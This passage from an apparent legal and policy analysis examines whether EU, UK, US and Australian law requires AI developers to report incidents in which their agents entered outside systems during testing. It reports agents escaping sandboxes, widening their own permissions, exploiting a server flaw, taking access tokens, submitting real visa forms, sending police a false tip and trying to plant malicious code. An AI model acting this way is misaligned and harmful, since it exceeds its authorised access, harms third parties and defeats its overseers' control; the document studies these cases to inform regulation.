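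The code gives signatories five days to report a "serious cybersecurity breach", a category that Article 3(49) doesn't contain. The code may only set a timetable for events that cause one of the four harms in the act, or it may commit signatories to reporting serious breaches even when they cause none of those harms. The second reading fits the code's wording better, because the code also sets a deadline for the removal of a model's weights, which may cause none of the four harms on the day it happens. A developer could still argue that a breach exposing only harmless figures isn't serious. A regulator could answer that a breach is serious if an agent runs commands on a government server without permission, whatever it finds there.

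If the five-day limit had applied to the Medicare intrusion, OpenAI would have had to report it by 17 August at the latest, 24 days before it emailed Services Australia, because its security team had documented the incident by 12 August. But the report would have gone to the European Commission, and EU confidentiality rules limit what the Commission can pass to a foreign government.

OpenAI seems to interpret the duty narrowly. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported in September that the company had not sent the AI Office a formal report about RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent researchers had found that OpenAI's agents targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the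 attempted exploitation. If OpenAI is right, it is hard to find any of the four harms, and even if the researchers are right, a failed attempt would be only a near miss.

Press accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the German wiki takeover. According to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026), researchers attributed 14,666 edits on the site, DseWiki, to 3,103 agents that used it as a noticeboard between 11 May and 2 July. The article connects this case with an incident report that Regnier confirmed receiving from OpenAI, though he declined to say when it had arrived. Euractiv later wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. Euractiv is probably right, because Regnier could also have been referring to the report on Hugging Face that the Commission had confirmed in July.

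### Models not yet on the market

Whether the reporting duty covers an intrusion during testing depends largely on Article 2(8). It excludes from the act any research, testing or development activity on AI before the system or model reaches the market or enters service, but adds that "testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion."

On the narrow reading, a developer owes the AI Office no incident report about a model it has not yet released. The act's definition of a general-purpose AI model supports this reading because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The limit for real-world testing may not apply when an agent escapes from a sandbox, because an escape is not a planned trial. Article 3(57) defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated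 environment, to gather data and check that the system conforms to the act. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the act, have warned that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase", according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*.

The Commission rejects this. Regnier told the same reporters that it can enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" if a provider suffers a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market. An unnamed official made a similar argument about models that break out of their test environment, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. The best support for this view in the text is Article 55, which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its release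 and use. A company must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold for systemic risk, which can happen before training ends. Both duties would lose much of their purpose if the act did not apply to a model until its release.

A more technical argument comes from the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, which treat a model's lifecycle as beginning with its large pre-training run, the first stage in which it learns from a large amount of data. Anything the provider later develops from that run, before or after release, belongs to the same lifecycle. If a developer sells a model in Europe and then trains an experimental variant from the same run, the guidelines would count the variant as part of a model already on the market. The exemption for work done before a model is put on the market would then no longer apply to the variant, though it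 would apply to a model from an entirely new run.

The evaluation that led to the Hugging Face intrusion involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced model that OpenAI had not released, according to EFE. If OpenAI had already placed Sol on the EU market, it could not rely on the exemption for that model. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

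In the Medicare case, OpenAI deliberately let the model use live websites to answer the kind of questions a user might ask, which looks much more like testing in real-world conditions than an escape does. The case could therefore fall outside the exemption even if the model came from a new pre-training run. OpenAI would reply that it was training a model, not checking whether a finished system conformed to the act.

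The narrow reading fits the wording better when a new model stays inside the company. It is weaker when the model shares a pre-training run with a released product, or when the developer deliberately connects it to other people's systems. Regnier's condition about the internal market does not appear in Article 2(8), though it resembles the definition of systemic risk. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

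The Commission may not have to prove that an intrusion was a serious incident. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). Under that theory, the Commission would still have to explain why the exemption for research does not cover the risk assessment too.

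### High-risk systems

Article 73 separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days. The act defines these systems mainly by their use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, so an agent looking up health statistics would not usually be one. In 2026 the European Union amended the act through Regulation 2026/1744, which postponed the duties for systems that are high-risk because of their use from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for those in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in July. When the Commission proposed the change, it was still preparing guidance on serious-incident reports for high-risk systems, according to the proposal published by the Council of the European Union.

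### The Commission's powers and its requests

The Commission could not enforce the duty in Article 55 for its first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to investigate providers of general-purpose models, order corrective measures and impose fines (Tech Policy Press, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

Under Article 91, the Commission can require a provider to hand over documents and any other information needed to show compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the information is insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, with outside experts if it wishes. Under Article 93, it can ask a provider to reduce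 a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model.

A fine can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The 7 per cent figure in some news coverage applies to banned uses of AI, not to this duty.

The Commission first requested information under Article 91 in late August. Euractiv reported the requests after an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) put the number of recipients at more than 30 on 26 August. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, which must be too late because they had already been reported by then. It also reports that the 30-odd companies received questions about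 copyright and training data, so their number is a misleading measure of safety enforcement. Some developers of the most advanced models received a separate set of questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Virkkunen said the Commission had not asked every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some of them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

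In October the Commission turned to the intrusions, which included the one involving Hugging Face and three that Anthropic found when it reviewed more than 140,000 of its evaluation runs. Hardwareluxx reports that a configuration error had connected Anthropic's test environments to the internet, and its Claude models had entered three organisations' live systems through weak passwords or unprotected access points. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises, without independent confirmation, a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had both supplied documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. On 9 October the Commission also convened its scientific panel, a group of independent experts, for a special meeting on models' loss of control. Under the act, the panel can issue a formal alert about a systemic risk,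 which can lead to an evaluation under Article 92.

On 6 November, Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the Commission also wanted to know how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The companies had filed incident reports, she said, but these did not give the Commission an overall picture, and it had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

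A request of this kind is the closest thing in EU law to a compelled attestation. The Commission can ask a company for a full count over a stated period and fine it if the answer is misleading. But the Commission must think to ask, and a company that has searched its records badly may give too low a number in good faith. Checking the answer also takes staff, and the AI Office had around 125 in October, according to The New Indian Express. Earlier in the year, Virkkunen said that 40 of its then 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

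KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the replies arrived on 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the answers.

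## Why cyber, privacy and criminal law leave a gap

Laws requiring organisations to report cyberattacks and leaks of personal data long predate AI reporting laws. Nearly all of them place the duty on the organisation that suffered the intrusion, so a developer whose agent breaks into somebody else's computer usually owes no report. The main hacking offences require an intention that nobody seems to have had in the 2026 cases.

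Requiring victims to report intrusions made sense when the intruders were criminals or foreign spies, who do not report themselves. An AI developer is an identifiable company that keeps records of what its agents do, and it may be the only party that knows of an intrusion, as OpenAI was in the Medicare case.

### Who must report under the existing laws

The EU's two main regimes are the NIS2 Directive, which covers the network security of important organisations, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The United States has the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) and a rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator, that requires listed companies to disclose attacks on Form 8-K. Australia's rules are in three acts. The United Kingdom has the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 (NIS Regulations), which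 the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would amend.

| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2, Article 23 | Essential and important organisations in listed sectors, including central government | Incident with a significant impact on their services | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report a month later | National cyber response team or regulator | In force through national laws, some of them late |
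| GDPR, Article 33 | The controller, which decides why and how to use personal data | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours where feasible | Data-protection authority | In force since 2018 |
| CIRCIA | Larger organisations in 16 critical-infrastructure sectors, and some smaller ones | Substantial cyber incident | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Binds nobody until a final rule takes effect |
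| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Listed companies | Cyber incident that is material to investors | Four business days after the company finds it material | The public, through the SEC | In force since December 2023 |
| Australia, Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 | Those responsible for listed infrastructure assets | Incident that affects the asset | 12 hours if it significantly affects availability, otherwise 72 | Australian Signals Directorate | In force |
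| Australia, Privacy Act 1988 | Federal agencies and most businesses with turnover above A$3 million | Breach of personal information they hold that is likely to cause serious harm | As soon as practicable, after up to 30 days to assess a suspicion | Information Commissioner and the people affected | In force |
| Australia, Cyber Security Act 2024 | Businesses with turnover above A$3 million, and those responsible for some infrastructure | Payment of a ransom | 72 hours | Australian Signals Directorate | Duty in force since May 2025 |
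| UK, NIS Regulations 2018 | Operators of essential services and some digital providers | Significant impact on the service | 72 hours | Sector regulator | In force |
| UK, Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | The same, plus data centres, IT providers and designated suppliers | Incident capable of a significant impact | Notice in 24 hours, report in 72 | Regulator and National Cyber Security Centre | Not yet law at the start of December |

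CIRCIA is the least settled of these. Congress passed it in 2022 and left the details to CISA, which proposed a rule in April 2024, missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 and then aimed for May 2026. The table follows the proposed rule. The GDPR may change too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring notification within 96 hours, and only for breaches likely to cause a high risk.

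The British bill would widen what victims must report the most. Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that operators of essential services currently have to report only incidents that disrupt the service. Foot Anstey's *Cyber Security & Resilience Bill* gives the example of criminals who enter a hospital's systems and wait before locking the staff out. The hospital does not have to report the intrusion during that wait, but under the bill it would have to. Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025) says the bill would require a first notice within 24 hours of awareness and a report within 72 hours.

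The victim's 24 or 72 hours to report begin when the victim becomes aware of the intrusion. If the victim has not detected the agent, that happens only when someone else tells them, so a developer that spends a month validating the facts before telling the victim delays the victim's report by a month.

The three Australian acts probably did not require anyone to report the Medicare intrusion. The organisation attacked was Services Australia, not OpenAI, but the Privacy Act applies to personal information, and OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had reached any medical records. A government statistics portal does not fit the infrastructure act's classes of asset, which include hospitals, ports and power grids, and nobody paid a ransom. Federal agencies follow a separate government security policy on reporting incidents, which does not bind AI companies. The government's review recommended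 clarifying what agencies must report and escalate, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

A British department would be in a similar position, because the bill as it stood did not cover government services. 10 Downing Street's release *We need to draw a line in the sand* promises only an amendment committing ministers to review whether the bill should cover them. The same release describes a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, thought AI tools had probably enabled. NIS2, by contrast, covers central government bodies.

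### When a developer is the one that must report

A developer has duties under these laws when it is itself the victim. If an outsider stole chatbot users' conversations from OpenAI, the company, as controller of that data, would have to notify European data-protection authorities. If it held the data on behalf of a business customer, it would be a processor and would have to tell the customer without undue delay. The theft of a model's weights could also trigger the SEC rule if the developer were listed and the loss were material to investors.

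The Hugging Face case is harder to classify because the agents compromised OpenAI's own research network on their way out, making OpenAI the first victim. CIRCIA's definition of a cyber incident covers events that endanger an information system "without lawful authority", and a lawyer could argue that agents which gave themselves wider permissions acted without that authority. But a report on those grounds would concern the damage inside OpenAI and might never mention Hugging Face. The argument also would not apply to the Medicare case.

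The SEC's rule does not cover an attack that harms only a third party. It applies to unauthorised occurrences "on or conducted through" a company's information systems, but only if they endanger those systems or the information in them. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that Meta, a listed company, disclosed in August that one of its models had exploited a flaw in an outside service during testing by the security firm Irregular. On those facts, Meta would have had little to file under Item 1.05. A developer without listed securities would not have to consider filing.

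An agent might also copy personal data from the victim to the developer's servers. The developer could then become a controller of that data, with no lawful reason to hold it. A data-protection authority might argue that the developer must report the access as a breach. The developer would answer that the breach was of the victim's security and the victim's data, and that Article 33 requires the victim to report it. The authority's argument seems worth making when patients' files are involved, but it doesn't apply to files without personal data.

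Developers may also come under cyber law as operators of infrastructure. Arzuaga's *A New Cyber Order* (2026) says the NIS Regulations already cover cloud computing services and online search engines. A developer may offer both. The bill would add data centres with a rated IT load of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the centre solely for its own needs. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* says a foreign operator is covered if it delivers the service in the UK. When an MP asked about security audits of OpenAI's British data storage, Kanishka Narayan named the bill as the expected means of overseeing data centres (*OpenAI*, 2025).

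This status wouldn't help the owner of a computer that an agent had entered from such a centre. According to the government's factsheet *Incident reporting*, the duty covers incidents that affect, or could affect, the systems behind the data centre service, and those systems can work perfectly while an agent uses the centre to attack a foreign ministry. Digital and managed service providers would also have to warn customers probably harmed by an incident, but the victim need not be a customer. OpenAI's agent targeted Services Australia's portal, and the intrusion didn't depend on the agency being one.

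Sometimes someone other than the developer runs the agent. The UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, ran 122 tests between 25 and 28 July with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them, according to eWeek. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities and tried, unsuccessfully, to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. A reporting duty that binds only the developer would miss such a case unless the tester had to tell the developer or report the event directly.

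### Hacking offences and intent

Criminal law does apply to the intruder, but its offences require a person with a guilty mind. Under section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by making a computer perform a function with intent to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes someone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and obtains information. A 2013 EU directive also requires member states to criminalise intentional unauthorised access.

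Software is not a legal person, so a prosecutor has to show that an employee or the company intended the intrusion. Nothing published suggests that the OpenAI staff who set the Medicare task wanted the agent to get past an access control.

The Hugging Face test comes closer to criminal intent, because its designers wanted the agents to attack computers. But they intended attacks on targets inside OpenAI's own test, which OpenAI could authorise, not unauthorised entry to Hugging Face's servers. Some offences accept recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, but generally only about the damage. Section 3 of the British act covers a person who is reckless about impairing a computer, but only if they know the act is unauthorised, so carelessness about where an agent might go is not enough.

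An Australian press account on HeadTopics says the OpenAI agent reached Medicare data "without breaking any current law". HeadTopics compiled the article from other reports with the help of an AI tool, so the phrase carries little legal authority. The article also reports that the Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry they had not begun an investigation or prosecution because nobody had formally reported a crime. That reason leaves open whether an offence was committed.

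The most relevant offence is section 478.1 of Australia's Criminal Code, which carries up to two years in prison. It has three elements:

- a person causes unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data, meaning data behind an access-control system;
- the person intends to cause that access or modification;
- the person knows that it is unauthorised.

A prosecutor could probably prove the first element. Under the code, a person causes access if their conduct "substantially contributes" to it, and starting an agent with web access arguably meets that test. OpenAI might dispute that an access-control system protected all the files its agent reached. Whether one did would depend on how the old portal worked.

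The published facts do not establish the other two elements. By OpenAI's account, it learned of the entry only afterwards, and learning of it later cannot establish that it intended the entry in June. The code lets a court treat a company as having intended an offence that it tacitly authorised, or that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated, but proving this would take internal evidence that nobody has produced. The code also attributes the acts of a company's "agent" to the company, but "agent" there means a representative with legal authority to act, so it does not cover an AI agent.

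Prosecutors may have a better argument in future cases. Under section 5.2 of the code, a person intends a result if they mean to bring it about or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Suppose a company knows that about 8 per cent of its test runs produce an unauthorised intrusion, which was the rate of unsanctioned actions of any kind in the UK institute's July tests. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one intrusion in 50 runs is 1 − (112/122)^50, or about 99 per cent. A company that did thousands of runs could hardly claim that it didn't expect an intrusion.

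This argument seems untested and has weaknesses. Many unsanctioned actions are not intrusions, and the institute had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, so the rate of intrusions in ordinary research could be far lower. A court might also hold that expecting some run to go wrong is different from being aware that a particular access will occur. But each incident a developer discovered would strengthen the argument, which gives developers a reason to search their records less thoroughly.

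So the press phrase is too strong. The agent's access was unauthorised, but there is no evidence that any person had the state of mind the offence requires. Tony Burke, the Home Affairs Minister, did not treat the existing law as adequate. He compared an AI system to a loaded weapon and thought nobody should be able to plead that they didn't know it was loaded. The government is considering a new offence of failing to prevent such conduct.

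Even a broader offence would not by itself ensure that a government learns of an intrusion. Police usually start investigating after a complaint, and a victim that hasn't noticed an intrusion won't report it. OpenAI informed the FBI after its agents escaped in July, according to The Next Web's *UK regulator says it is watching rogue AI agents*, but Hugging Face had already detected the break-in itself.

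### The British government's position

In February 2026, when asked about AI and cyber threats, the British government replied that existing rules already applied. Baroness Lloyd (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, listed data protection, competition, equality law and online safety. Of these, only data protection includes a general duty to report breaches, and that duty applies only when personal data is involved. The AI Security Institute's testing of advanced models was voluntary. In July, Narayan, by then minister for AI, told Parliament that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach.

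Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the one involving Hugging Face, whether he thought them adequate, and whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient. She asked for a reply by 18 September and intended to publish it, but the committee does not appear to have published one.

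The minister's next substantial move came on 12 October in a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026). He announced a specialist capability for responding to major incidents involving agents and said he would consider how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could better protect essential services. He wrote that the government "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks. In a speech the same day, he cited the Australian intrusion and called a breach of Britain's own defences "likely, if not inevitable" (LBC, *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*). He also promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (Eastern Eye, *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*).

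The government promised less on near misses. It would look at how to identify and report them and work out the details of any measures with Parliament, technical experts and operators, according to *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026), a summary by the law firm HSF Kramer. That left open whether the developer, the operator of the attacked system or both would report them.

A week later the government tabled an amendment to the bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as learning how AI cyber incidents occur and preventing repeats. It reports that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry will follow. The government also proposed sharing information internationally only with the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Australia.

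Commentators disagree about how much power the new clause gives. Smith (2026), in the critical opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that ministers could inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world, and that a developer could become a "critical supplier" if an energy company used its model. But as Hunton describes the bill, a regulator must designate critical suppliers, so an energy company's use of a model would not be enough. Miller, a vendor of security for AI agents, argues in *Cyber security* that the clause is too weak. He says it lets the government gather information about an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent.

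Miller objects that a company cannot lose oversight it never had, and the Medicare case supports him. OpenAI found that intrusion only in retrospect, so it could argue that it had no live oversight to lose, though it would find it harder to deny a loss of control. The power also depends on officials knowing to ask, as does the European Commission's power to request information.

When MPs debated the bill on 24 November, Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, and he said he might have to write to her. The government had also resisted a proposal from Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, for a power to shut down a malfunctioning AI model. Eight days before the debate, a House of Lords committee had published a report urging ministers to widen the scope of cyber security regulation (covered in Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats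 from hostile states, peers warn*).

At the start of December, the government was still promising to pass the bill. By then, Burnham had included prompt incident reporting by AI developers among the safeguards he wants other countries to agree to during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

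## The case for company discretion and light duties

Governments learned of most of the 2026 intrusions because a company chose to tell them. Some officials would still rely largely on voluntary disclosure and negotiated agreements, while putting public effort into better defences. The clearest defenders of this approach are officials in Washington and Singapore. OpenAI and Anthropic, which would keep their discretion over what to report, have both said they would welcome a law.

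### Defences that work without a report

On 7 October 2026 Alex Yam, a member of Singapore's parliament, asked whether AI developers had to notify local authorities promptly of incidents. Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state for digital development, replied that Singapore "certainly welcomes" companies that take responsibility and fix problems quickly. But he said malicious actors can also adapt public models, so "we cannot just wait for other people to tell us" about a hack (AsiaOne, *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'*, 2026). He placed the responsibility on Singapore's own organisations, especially those running critical infrastructure, to secure their systems and use AI to find weaknesses earlier.

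Criminals who run freely available models will not comply with a reporting duty, and their agents may look for the same kind of neglected portal that OpenAI's agent entered in June. An agency that repairs the portal stops both kinds of intruder. Hugging Face caught its intruder without help from OpenAI, which shows that a well-defended organisation can do so.

Services Australia did not notice its intruder and took the portal offline only because OpenAI wrote to report the intrusion. Tan did not deny that reports are useful, and he said Singapore would keep reviewing its incident-reporting rules. A day earlier, his colleague Josephine Teo had told parliament that no Singapore government agency had received a report of a cyberattack by an unsupervised AI agent, though an Australian minister could truthfully have said the same of Australia's agencies in August.

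### The case against fixing a duty in law now

Supporters of the American approach argue that a voluntary scheme running now is better than a mandatory one that arrives years late, according to The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. CIRCIA, the reporting law for critical infrastructure that Congress passed in 2022, is a good example of such a delay because it still does not bind anyone.

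They can also point out that legislators guess badly about new technology. California's definition of a critical safety incident is about deception and mass casualties, but the agents of 2026 mostly got into places like a statistics portal. Federal agencies did better with guidance. On 16 October, three months after Hugging Face disclosed its breach, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in the training and evaluation of agents. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reproduces their definition of a "super intelligence control incident" ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). The definition covers significant actions that an agent takes without instruction and that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator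 uses to limit the task or ensure human oversight.

That definition requires no deception, injury or catastrophic risk. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that it applies even if no one outside the developer is affected. The Medicare intrusion would probably qualify, since a task's limits can be implicit and OpenAI had not asked for a break-in. The agencies can also revise the definition without waiting for a legislature.

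Tan reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite premise, that the risks of agents are "extensions of existing challenges". This suggests adapting the rules a country already has. If he is right, the novelty of the events is a poor reason to wait, because regulators have decades of experience with cyber incidents.

The economic argument is about competition, chiefly with China. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Force, the White House unit that coordinates AI policy. He wants candid talks with companies to keep the government informed while "not holding people back from making these developments", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. A Justice Department memorandum of 13 October also asks the department's new AI task force to advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation",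 according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The Decoder, a technology news site, argues that mandatory government reviews before release would favour large, well-funded companies over smaller ones.

These are good arguments against making companies wait for permission to release a model. They are much weaker against incident reports, which delay nothing and take little effort to write on a form as short as California's. The main burden is searching for intrusions. In July, Anthropic reviewed its transcripts, the records of what its models did in tests. Repeating that review regularly would take staff and computing time.

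Candid reporting can also expose a company to legal risk. A useful report covers what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, and Hoefer observes that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. A company that must report may therefore let its lawyers write as little as the law allows. It may disclose more if it trusts the recipient and can choose what to include. This is probably the best argument for discretion, because it concerns the quality of the information governments get. But it depends on companies choosing to be candid even when that could hurt them.

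### Distrust of state powers

The Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic gives developers a reason to fear reporting their failures to officials. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop limits on the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, Trump ordered agencies to stop using them. The Pentagon said it would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for suppliers from hostile countries. Trump threatened to use the "Full Power of the Presidency" if Anthropic did not help with the transition, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Trump directs U.S. agencies to toss Anthropic's AI*.

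In October, Anthropic was still warning investors, in the filing for its planned stock-market listing, that its public positions on AI policy could leave it "disproportionately or selectively targeted by particular governmental bodies", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas*. Companies list many risks in such filings, and this warning does not show that anyone had taken new action against Anthropic. But if a company admits that its models broke into government websites, an official who already dislikes the company could use the admission against it.

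This argument works better against informal demands than against statutes. A statute can name one recipient, limit what that recipient does with a report and let a court review any penalty. A company facing an official with no defined powers has none of these protections and cannot predict the consequences of speaking openly or staying silent. Anthropic drew this conclusion too. Its draft federal bill would let only the Commerce Department seek to halt a model, and only by asking a federal judge, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

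### The federal record to September 2026

The United States started with a heavier approach, then tried a light one at length. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of AI systems that posed risks to national security, the economy or public health and safety to share safety test results with the government before release. In 2024 the Commerce Department also proposed a rule that, Fast Company reported, would have covered companies' work on frontier models, their cybersecurity and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to draw out a model's dangerous abilities.

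Neither measure was an incident-reporting law. But the Hugging Face intrusion happened during a test of hacking ability, and under the Commerce proposal developers would have reported the outcomes of such tests, so the developer might have mentioned the escape in its report.

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that his administration replaced many of Biden's AI policies with orders meant to speed up development. The Commerce proposal never took effect. No federal law or rule now requires AI developers to report security incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo.

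In May 2026 the administration looked ready to change course because Anthropic's Mythos model had proved alarmingly good at finding security flaws. The Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). A day later Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the White House was studying an order that would require developers to prove their models safe before releasing them, "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but postponed it that day, saying he did not want to undermine the American position in the AI competition, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

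The order he signed on 2 June required no approval. It asks developers to voluntarily submit their most capable models for up to 30 days of government cybersecurity tests before release, as Rozen reported for Reuters. It also asks the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute repairs, a measure that fits Tan's thinking well. But it does not compel companies to share information about their latest models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

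Officials completed the testing framework in August, after the Hugging Face intrusion, but it had no process for companies to report real-world incidents publicly. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also reported that the White House kept the text secret and did not let industry representatives scan or photograph the final copy, so companies worked largely from memory. The main federal body for testing models has an annual budget of $15 million, about a sixth of its British counterpart's, according to figures in Delo.

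On 29 September Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised controls to monitor what their models can do, internal teams to run those controls, outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams. The teams and auditors should be in place by the end of 2026, and the committee should meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

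The accord commits the companies to finding and fixing security problems. According to Delo, it does not require them to notify regulators and sets no deadlines for reporting. If so, a company could find an intrusion like the Medicare one, correct its own set-up, tell nobody, and still comply with the accord.

### Anthropic's disclosures and the demand of 9 October

Ten days after the accord, Anthropic published a report on a new set of incidents. The day before, it had told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 applications for non-immigrant visas through the department's website, one in May and 19 in August. According to an official cited in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), the department processed none of them and no agency system was compromised. Anthropic had meant the model to fill in a practice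 copy of the form. Hoefer explains that when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted that.

Anthropic's report described four types of unintended behaviour, according to Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives examples beyond the visa forms:

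- Claude Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw that let it run commands on the server, and used it to finish its calculations.
- Claude Haiku 4.5, working through example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved homicide.
- Claude Mythos 5 took working access tokens from a file that a local government's property map sends to every browser, and used them to reach public data that the government charges for.
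- Several models used free link-shortening services to get round a length limit in Anthropic's own tools.

Only the first of these is a plain break-in. Anthropic considered the whole group much less serious than the intrusions it had disclosed in July and September. It had briefed the White House and notified each agency involved, and left most of the affected organisations unnamed, as some had requested. Supporters of discretion can fairly cite this, since a victim may need time to repair its systems before the public hears of a weakness. The Philadelphia police chose to identify themselves and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

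The Super Intelligence Force, then five days old, responded the same day with a statement that referred to "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems". It said that notifying those affected and repairing the harm was a critical national security obligation and "not optional". RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* reports that the Force also expected companies to cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement, and that it would not tolerate late reports or inadequate repairs.

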